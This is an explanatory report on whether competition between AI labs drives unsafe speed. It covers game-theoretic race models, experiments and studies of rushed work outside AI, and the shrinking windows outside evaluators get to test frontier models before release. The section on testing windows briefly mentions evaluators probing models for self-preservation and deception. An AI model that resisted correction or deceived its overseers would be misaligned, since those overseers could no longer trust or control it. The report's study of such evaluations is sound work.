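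The effect of enmity, e, is easiest to see when all the teams know each other's capabilities. If the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e) × s. The runner-up therefore holds back only if s is no greater than d / e, and a leader that chooses more safety than this will be overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity (e = 1), the winning AI is safe 20% of the time. If enmity is half as strong, it is safe 40% of the time.

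The average gap between the two most capable teams shrinks as more teams join the race. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the average gap is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. At full enmity, the average risk therefore rises from 67% to 83%. The danger is greatest when skill matters little compared with willingness to take risks, because the gaps are then small.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the race becomes more dangerous as teams know more about their own and one another's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut back on safety, while a team unsure of its position may cut back less.

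### Whether more money means more danger

Unlike these two models, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), lets the amount of money in the industry change. This makes it the most relevant to whether investment causes unsafe speed. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Resources put into speed improve a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Resources put into safety lower the risk of "doom", the paper's word for an existential catastrophe, but delay AGI.

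In their simplest comparison, the industry's total resources stay fixed but are divided among more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger share of its resources to speed and a smaller share to safety, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of doom once it arrives is higher. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda said in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

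They also identify a critical market size above which the expected value of achieving AGI changes from positive to negative for a firm, but firms race anyway.

The earlier example reproduces this with one change. Suppose every lab loses 1 if any lab causes a disaster, the same amount that a lab gains from a safe win. The equilibrium speed becomes (n − 1) / (3n − 1). With two labs, the risk of disaster is 20% and each lab expects to gain 0.20. With three, the risk is 25% and each expects to gain nothing. With five, the risk is 29% and each expects to lose 0.14.

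A lab in the five-way race would still do worse by quitting. The other four would carry on with a 27% risk of disaster, so the lab that quit would expect to lose 0.27 with no chance of the prize. Dziuda gives the same reason why firms would race at a loss. A catastrophe would hit them whether or not they were in the market, so they might as well take part and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by treating investment in AGI as an option that a firm can exercise now or later. It describes a "suicide region" in which competition forces firms to invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they project a negative net present value. The paper proposes legal liability as a remedy. If a lab can't predict how misaligned its system will be at deployment, well-designed liability for smaller disasters could also deter deployments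 that might lead to extinction.

These results complicate the growth critics' argument. A firm above the critical size is trying to avoid the worse position of being exposed to a rival's mistakes with no share in the rival's success, rather than pursuing growth it expects to enjoy. The prize still matters, because a smaller one would give every firm less reason to hurry.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but that the effect on the risk of doom at arrival depends on the number of firms. More resources can lower that risk when the industry is below the critical market size, because developers can fund safety as well as capability, but they raise it when the industry is above that size. Presumably a firm that expects to gain from AGI has more reason to spend part of any extra money on safety than one that expects to lose.

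So more investment doesn't always mean more danger. A billion dollars may reduce the risk if an existing lab can spend it on both aims, but may raise the risk if it pays for a new competitor. An investment boom funds both existing labs and new competitors.

Even when extra money lowers the risk at arrival, it can raise the chance of catastrophe in the near term, because AGI also arrives sooner. For example, suppose that extra money cuts the risk at arrival from 20% to 15% but raises the chance that AGI arrives within ten years from 50% to 80%. The chance of catastrophe within those ten years then rises from 10% to 12%. Nobody has measured the critical market size, so it isn't clear whether today's market is above or below it.

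The race may also determine how much money is invested in AI. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue. In the model, firms invest more than the benefits to society justify. The paper examines the risk of a financial crash, not an AI catastrophe, but it gives a reason to expect rivalry to draw in resources well beyond what customer demand would support.

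Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think several policies could help in some circumstances, including mergers, controls on resources, ways for firms to make binding commitments and a cautious public project. They also suggest why lab leaders call for regulation while building as fast as they can. Rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety, so a firm may want them for selfish reasons. On this account, statements like Pachocki's would be sincere but self-interested. However, rules can also protect established firms from new competitors, and the model's finding that fewer firms are safer also favors those firms.

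### What a month of delay is worth to a lab

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the separate incentives to hurry. His model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all the labs have at stake.

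Slowing down gives safety research more time to accumulate before each new level of capability, but it also prolongs state risk, the danger from AI that already exists. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only add to that danger, and labs would have no reason to slow down, even under a rule that bound them all. Gan calls the net effect "the value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over time. A cumulative hazard of 12% corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of about 11%.

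Under Gan's baseline numbers, with three labs, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a lab through discounting, the ordinary preference for getting money sooner, and another 2.5% through better odds of winning the commercial prize. The lab bears only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, so it will wait a month only if doing so removes at least three times the combined 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a rule that applied to all three labs, they would count the whole hazard and nobody's odds of winning would change, so a month that removed 0.25% would be worth waiting for.

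In general, the hurdle for a racing lab is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ (kappa) measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 7.5% and π = 0.5, the 8.3% consists of 0.25% from discounting, 0.5% from the hazard externality (each lab ignoring the risk it imposes on the others) and 7.5% from the contest.

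| Situation | Computing power used for research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, each counting all the hazard from its own research | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Three labs, with a prize that ignores speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
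| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The contest's share of the improvement that a common rule would bring depends on whether the contest ends before or after labs count all the hazard from their own research. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total improvement. If labs count all the hazard first, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only 39% of the total. The average over the two orders is 65%. Neither the contest nor the uncounted hazard produces such a fast race alone, because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private gain from speed.

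These figures rest on assumptions rather than estimates of how real labs behave. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, then chooses κ so that the model produces that share. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever gap discounting and the hazard externality leave unexplained. The same gap would appear if founders badly underestimated the danger or wanted to be first for its own sake. The 18 months and the 75% are also judgments, taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

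The split also depends on the level of danger. When Gan lowers the probability of catastrophe at full speed from 75% to 25%, the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. Below about 12%, the labs would put more than half their computing power into research even without a contest. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. Gan points out that his figure should be higher than most published estimates because it assumes a fast takeoff. Even so, lab leaders who privately think the risk is about 5% would hurry even without a rival.

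In the main version of Gan's model, each lab races harder as more labs join. This version assumes that the number of labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each new lab instead adds its own hazard, the contest's part of the hurdle peaks at three labs, and labs may slow down as more join. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in every case he calculates, up to five labs.

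Restraint by a single lab achieves fairly little. If one of the three adopts the research share that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because competitors in their model respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too. In Gan's model, that response depends on the size of the prize. When three labs are nearly level and the prize is worth less than three times what each keeps whether or not it wins, slight restraint by one makes the others speed up.

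Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 under which six companies promised safety controls and outside audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before. The accord could still reduce risk by making labs spend more on safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, although the labs would offset part of the benefit by raising their research share to 75%. The same safety spending under a common rule would lower the probability to 4%.

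The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from the assumptions, since the accord doesn't cover the only thing labs choose in the model. In practice, an auditor who finds a serious fault might delay a release for months. Gan says his model doesn't measure how well audits work.

A bigger problem is that in the 25% case, the labs put a quarter of their computing power into safety and three quarters into research, which leaves none for customers. The same is true of the race between four or five labs. Gan's labs can do this because their payoff doesn't include revenue from customers. A real lab with years of computing bills ahead of it would need that revenue, so it would have to divert some computing power from research to customers. The model can't show whether that would slow the race, because the revenue would also pay for more chips.

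Gan finds that complete openness also removes the incentive to race. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research. Labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave a good deal out, and their releases also reach foreign rivals, who are not in the model.

### When rivals can hold each other to a slower pace

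In Gan's model, labs choose a speed once and keep it. Real labs watch one another and can change course, so rivals may follow a lab that slows down or respond to one that cheats. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model such a race between two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (the maximum). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is below the threshold. When that firm is above it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk grows or stays the same as the firm's distance above the threshold increases.

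A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race. This is the extra profit growth that both get when they race instead of advancing with the safety threshold, and the danger is too small to outweigh it.
- Above (1 − g) × α, racing is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. This is what a firm gives up by slowing down alone against a rival that keeps racing, and the danger is now large enough to make even that worthwhile for the leader.
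- Between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other.

In one numerical example, α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, and both firms would prefer pacing. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start, because it gets a short safe interval and loses its lead. The leader would slow down if it believed the rival would also pace after catching up.

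This middle range could describe AI labs that all say they would slow down if the others did. Firms in this range don't need a government to force them to keep pace with safety, but they do need some reason to trust each other. In the paper, the threat of a race can provide that reason. Both firms keep pace with safety as long as neither has raced, and if either does, both race from then on. This threat works only if each firm can see what the other is doing.

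Pacing also has to begin early. A firm that is behind gains nothing from slowing down, because the danger comes from the more capable firm. So the leader must pause, and it will do so only if safety isn't too far behind capabilities. If that gap is large, waiting means giving up too much growth while existing AI remains dangerous, so the leader prefers to keep its lead and accept the risk.

Hidden progress makes pacing agreements harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a model becomes visible to rivals, and starts to earn money and cause danger, only after a fixed delay, so a lab that breaks an agreement can race in secret for that long. If safety advances at half of full speed and the delay is six months, the lab gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards. Pacing can survive any delay when the hazard is very high,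 but when the hazard is in the middle range, it can hold only if the delay is below a threshold.

Labs keep some models unreleased, as OpenAI did with the one behind its Millennium Prize proof. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay by tracking internal research. This would support pacing only if rivals learned what the evaluators found, and Gan notes that the White House Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results.

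Information about rivals makes the race more dangerous in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's 2016 model. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, each team in that model makes a single irreversible choice, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In the 2026 model, firms can respond to what they learn, so they can use the same information to catch a rival that cheats. Frontier labs release AI models every few months and can change plans between releases, which makes the 2026 race model the better guide. However, a lab that is about to launch and learns that a rival is days behind is closer to the situation in the 2016 model.

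The weakest part of Fudenberg and Koh's model is probably the safety threshold, which both firms can locate exactly and which moves at the same speed however much they spend on safety. In reality, nobody knows how capable an AI system can become before current safety methods fail, and the labs disagree about it. A lab that believed it was still below the threshold would appear to its rivals to be cheating, and could set off the race that the threat was meant to prevent.

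### Changing the assumptions

Critics of race models often object to two of the assumptions in the small example at the start. One is that safety never helps a lab to win. If a unit of resources spent on safety attracts a fifth as much business as a unit spent on speed, the equilibrium risk falls from 33% to 17% with two labs and from 44% to 31% with five. If it attracts a third as much, two labs take no risk.

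Whether this applies to AI depends on which kind of safety customers pay for. If competition mainly rewards preventing ordinary failures, as Trout argues, the pursuit of sales would not reduce the risk studied in these economic models.

The other assumption is that a lab loses nothing except the prize in a disaster. Some people find race models implausible because a founder would die in the catastrophe too. If a disaster costs every lab ten times what a safe win is worth, the risk falls to 4% with two labs and 7% with five. Labs still race, but self-preservation removes most of the danger. This holds only if the labs judge the danger correctly. A founder who thinks speed is a tenth as dangerous as it is will take far greater risks, and competition may favor such founders because they are the most willing to hurry.

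*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is the better choice whatever the other side does. Those who favor racing usually describe it that way, but the paper argues that they overestimate what the winner would gain and overlook that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If each side would rather hold back when the other does, the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and assurances may be enough to change the outcome. This is the situation in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. In their lower range, where the danger is small compared with the profits from speed, assurances would achieve nothing.

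Investors hardly appear in these models. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, where the prize is not mainly commercial. The models therefore support the view that rivalry can cause unsafe speed, but they don't show that the rivalry has to come from a need for growth.

Pressure from investors could enter these models as a higher discount rate, because a company that must show results soon will give less weight to later years. Fudenberg and Koh find that impatience makes pacing harder to sustain when the danger rises with the distance above safety, but not when the danger is constant. In Gan's formula, the discount rate is multiplied by the number of labs, so even a modest increase in the rate matters. Gan sets the rate at 3% a year, which is low for a company financed by investors who expect very fast growth. At 24% a year,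 or 2% a month, discounting and the hazard externality together would account for 6 percentage points of the 8.3% hurdle, and the contest would have to account for only the remaining 2.3.

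## Experiments and measured races outside AI

The economic models have to assume how competitors react to danger and to one another. Researchers can observe some of these reactions directly, though mostly in settings very different from a frontier lab, such as online games, competition between scientists, and government offices working to a deadline.

### A race between two players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 340 finished. Each participant played a company in a race for "technological supremacy" against one randomly chosen opponent. The instructions didn't mention AI.

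In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Players also earned points each round: 1 each if both chose safe, 2 each if both chose unsafe, and 2.4 for the unsafe player and 0.6 for the safe one if they chose differently. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length of a race was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

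Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback. Their risk was the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk.

Two players who always chose safe could expect 59 points each: half the prize, plus 1 point for each of nine rounds. Two who always chose unsafe would get 68 each, but only if they had no setback.

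| Maximum risk | Expected points each if both always choose safe | Expected points each if both always choose unsafe | Share of choices that were unsafe, from round 2 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 60% or 90%, players would have done much better if they had all chosen safe, yet they chose unsafe more than half the time. Part of the reason is that against an opponent who always chooses safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize by half a step. Even at the 90% maximum, that one choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points instead of 59.

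Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict how often they chose the unsafe option.

The researchers added the 10% group later. It chose the unsafe option more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation, although one caption in the paper reverses the difference. The comparison is less reliable because the researchers ran the groups in different months, and because South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group.

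### Ahead, level and behind

The claim in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing their registered predictions fail. They looked at 2,888 decisions by 338 players to find what had happened just before each unsafe choice.

The opponent's last move mattered most. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A player who would otherwise choose it half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

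The effect of position is more complicated. The table below, derived from the fullest version of the analysis, compares a player's odds of choosing unsafe with the odds for a player who is level with the opponent and has just been through the same kind of round. To fall a full step behind, a player has to choose safe twice while the opponent chooses unsafe.

| Previous round | Odds when one step behind | Odds when one step ahead |
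|---|---|---|
| Both chose safe | 34% higher | 26% lower |
| Player safe, opponent unsafe | 8% higher | 8% lower |
| Player unsafe, opponent safe | 16% lower | 19% higher |
| Both chose unsafe | 19% lower | 23% higher |

So players who had just played safe were more likely to take a risk if they were behind, which is the pattern the paper's title describes. The title leaves out that players who had just taken a risk were more likely to take another if they were ahead.

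Even that pattern is fragile. In the fullest version of the analysis, the effect of position after two safe choices has a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual cutoff of 0.05. Leaving out each player's first move raises it to 0.113. In the preregistered type of regression, the effects of position and of the opponent's last move both narrowly miss the cutoff.

Nobody assigned players to be ahead or behind, either. Players fell behind because they had chosen safe more often than their opponents, so those behind were probably more cautious to begin with. This could hide part of a real effect of being behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect.

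A more basic limit is that the experiment had no group that played alone, so it can't show that competition makes people less safe. An unsafe choice earned more points in every round whatever the opponent did, so some people might have made it just as often without one.

If the position effect holds up, it would still add something to the economic models, many of which treat the labs as identical. Two races with the same number of labs and the same prize could differ in danger because one has a clear leader and in the other a careful lab has just lost its lead. The effect of the opponent's last move also suggests that similar races could differ in danger, since one risky step could set off a series of them.

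### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they often race to publish first. In the peer-reviewed economics article *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) use these races to measure how competition affects quality.

To solve a protein's structure, a scientist usually grows crystals of it, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Better crystals give better data, and more time spent fitting gives a better model, so the scientist has to decide when the work is good enough. Almost all results go into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 structures by the end of the period studied. Hill and Stein compare projects at the 90th percentile of scientific potential with those at the 10th.

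| Quantity | How Hill and Stein measure it | High-potential projects compared with low-potential ones |
|---|---|---|
| Potential | Citations predicted from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers on it | (the basis of the comparison) |
| Competition | Whether another team was solving the same or a nearly identical protein at the same time | 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race |
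| Speed | Dated milestones in each project | More than two months faster |
| Quality | An index of three technical scores that the archive calculates or checks itself | About 0.7 standard deviations lower |

If the scores follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.7 standard deviations takes a project from the middle of the field to roughly the bottom quarter. The most important proteins therefore tended to get the worst structures. Hill and Stein argue this happens because a bigger prize draws in more teams, and each team then publishes sooner for fear that another will publish first.

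Important proteins may simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein adjust for measures of complexity, which barely changes their estimates. They also examine structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that solve a wide variety of structures for others to use. These groups care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80% of everyone else's.

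If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall as steeply with potential in the structural genomics groups as it does among other scientists. Hill and Stein find a steeper fall among the other scientists. Suppose, for illustration, that quality fell by 0.3 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and by 0.7 among the others. Difficulty could account for the first 0.3, and competition might explain the remaining 0.4. The comparison assumes that potential and difficulty are related to the same degree for both kinds of team, which may not be quite true, because the structural genomics groups choose their proteins for different reasons.

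Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project seemed. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. Survey answers are weaker evidence than actual behavior, but the random variation rules out difficulty as the explanation. The three approaches have different weaknesses but reach the same conclusion, so Hill and Stein's case that competition lowers quality is strong.

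The penalty for losing these races is smaller than many scientists probably fear. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that the winners get more attention, but that teams beaten to a result are only 2.6% less likely to publish. People evidently cut corners for rewards much smaller than a winner-take-all prize.

Later teams usually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same protein again, but this normally takes a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. It would have cost less for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion in total since 1971, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion if they allow for other estimates of the cost per structure.

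### Drug approvals before a deadline

A deadline can also make people rush even when they have no rival. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs until 1992, when Congress let it charge companies fees in return for faster decisions. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

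Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. They studied these drugs instead of comparing fast reviews with slow ones. That comparison would provide little evidence about the effect of haste, because officials can quickly approve a drug that is plainly safe.

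The FDA pointed out mistakes in their data. Carpenter acknowledged them and published new figures, but said the agency's records contained errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the other drugs. That is about 13 drugs, where a 5% rate would have produced four or five. With numbers this small, reclassifying a few drugs could change the result substantially.

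Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with data from a longer period and found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Drugs approved then had higher rates of market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Based on records of the FDA's advisory committees, they suspected that deadlines most harm the last stage of a review, when officials should be settling label warnings and risk management plans. They also note that deadlines could do more good than harm if patients gain enough from getting drugs sooner.

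In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 analysis left out obvious confounding variables and used data with clear errors. When they cleaned the data and added the variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. The FDA deadlines by themselves are therefore weak evidence that haste causes harm.

Better support comes from deadlines that no law imposes. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied drug approvals in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.64% of approvals, more than twice the share an even spread would give. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges later had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and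 the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

This comparison is more convincing than one based on review times because the calendar month has no obvious connection with how dangerous a drug is. Officials still choose which drugs to finish before the holidays, and they may leave the difficult ones until last, so it isn't a random experiment. But Cohen and colleagues reach a conclusion similar to Carpenter's without relying on the statutory deadlines at the center of the earlier dispute.

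### What carries over to frontier labs

These studies mostly bear on one step in the argument about AI, from speed to lower safety. The protein and drug studies compare hurried work with similar work done under less pressure. Nobody can make this comparison for frontier labs, because they all have rivals and investors. The direction of the effect probably carries over to AI, because the people who hurried were trained professionals who knew that quality mattered in their field. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because there is no way to convert the quality of a protein structure into a risk from AI.

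Higher stakes might make labs more careful than players in the online race. A player who wins £2 has little reason to think hard, while a lab with billions of dollars at risk can employ safety teams and has a reputation to protect. In Hill and Stein's data, though, the most valuable projects were the most rushed, so a large prize doesn't guarantee care. The players also bore all the danger of their own choices, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people outside the lab, which gives the lab less reason to be careful.

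Mistakes in AI may also be harder to repair. Researchers can replace a poor protein structure with a better one. An AI lab can fix some faults after a release, but it can't undo a catastrophe or recall a model that anyone can download.

None of these studies measured pressure from shareholders or revenue targets, although some of the protein scientists worked in industry. Scientists hurried for credit, and regulators apparently hurried to meet their own targets. So the evidence gives little support to the idea that growth incentives are necessary for unsafe speed. It gives some support to O'Neill and colleagues' proposal to turn the core AI labs into not-for-profit bodies, because the publicly funded protein groups, the closest measured example of such bodies, rushed important work less. However, those groups could let someone else publish first, and a government lab that feared a foreign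 rival might not be able to do the same.

The drug studies are the most useful for thinking about investors. A funding condition or payment date could act as a deadline for a lab even when no competitor is close. If so, models released just before such dates should have more faults than models released at other times.

A researcher could test the position effect in a similar way, by comparing how long a lab tests its models when it is ahead with how long it tests them just after a rival overtakes it. There would be few releases to compare, and testing time is only a rough measure of safety. Hill and Stein had quality scores that an independent archive calculated the same way for every structure, but no such scores exist for the safety of AI models.

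## Release dates and the time left for safety testing

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 set off the first well-documented rush. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, unveiled one for its Bing search engine the next day, and Google opened Bard to the public in March. In April the New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Microsoft staff, including ethicists, had warned in writing in 2022 that the technology behind a planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Both companies released their chatbots anyway. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates.

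Soon after a rival's launch, Google overruled the employees responsible for evaluating its product. But their objections don't show how much testing the company skipped, and Microsoft's staff raised their own objections months before ChatGPT came out. To learn whether labs test less under competitive pressure, one would need to know how long they tested each model and what their competitors were doing at the time.

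### From six months to a few days

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that GPT-4 had six months of testing before its 2023 release, while testers had only days with OpenAI's new model, o3. Some had less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. Windows Central adds that the cut affected OpenAI's own safety staff as well as outside groups. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This is direct testimony that rivalry shortened the tests, though a tester may not know why managers chose a release date.

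The six months probably cover the whole testing effort for GPT-4, while the "days" are what individual testers got. In GPT-4's system card (the safety report a lab publishes with a model), OpenAI doesn't state how long any outside tester had access, only that it began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before the launch. OpenAI also had no close rival at the time, since GPT-4 went on to lead for almost a year. GPT-4's longer testing therefore fits the claim that competition shortens tests, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that nobody yet had ready-made tests for such a model.

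Following the same tester and the same lab over time is fairer. The system card quotation and most of the figures below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked. It covers only models with a published testing duration. The GPT-6 Astra figure comes from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

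| Outside tester and lab | Model | Release | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, OpenAI | o1-mini and o1-preview | September 2024 | 12 and 6 days |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR, OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5 | August 2025 | three weeks |
| METR, OpenAI | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | two weeks |
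| UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | less than a week |
| UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days |
| SecureBio, OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 8 days |
| SecureBio, OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 6 days, of which 4 were business days |

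METR is a nonprofit that mainly tests how far a model can work on its own, especially on AI research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looked for signs of misalignment, such as self-preservation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The times in the table are for outside testers only. Labs don't usually publish how long their own staff spent testing.

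METR's time to test OpenAI's models roughly tripled between early 2025 and that August, while different labs kept taking the lead, and then fell by a third. This is hard to reconcile with competition steadily shortening testing time. The British institute's time with Claude did fall sharply in early 2026, but its American counterpart had one week each for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. SecureBio's testing time fell by two days.

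Outside testers had little access to begin with. *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators*, a forum post from around the time Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, found only one recent case of a lab letting outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Even then, Google DeepMind shared only a version with its safety training in place.

Differences in how long labs give outside testers access don't closely match competitive pressure either. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, recorded the longest continuous access that each lab gave any outside tester before a release. It was two to three weeks for OpenAI's GPT-5, three to five weeks for Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. As a late entrant trying to catch up, xAI should have been in the greatest hurry. However, xAI reported its own figure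 in response to a survey and didn't name its testers.

Nearly all these windows are short by the evaluators' own standard. AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation groups have adopted, says that testing a substantially new system often takes at least 20 business days. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also treats 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. Among the models in the table, only GPT-5 came close. METR received a first version four weeks before the launch, though its evaluation took three weeks.

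### What evaluators lose

By July 2026, some testers were getting days to test a model instead of the weeks they used to get, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often had to share one connection to the model with other testers, and a usage cap kept them from running large evaluations in the time they had. In September, the head of policy at Palisade Research, another evaluation group, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

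A short testing window matters if it changes what the testers do, as it did in two cases. SecureBio narrowed its assessment of GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI agreed to give it five business days, and SecureBio then got four. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its launch. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it thought it would need to develop new experiments, which would take a long time. Nobody has shown that a longer test would have found a dangerous fault in either model. Still, these cases are better evidence of a smaller safety margin than a count of days, because they involve specific work that evaluators would otherwise have done.

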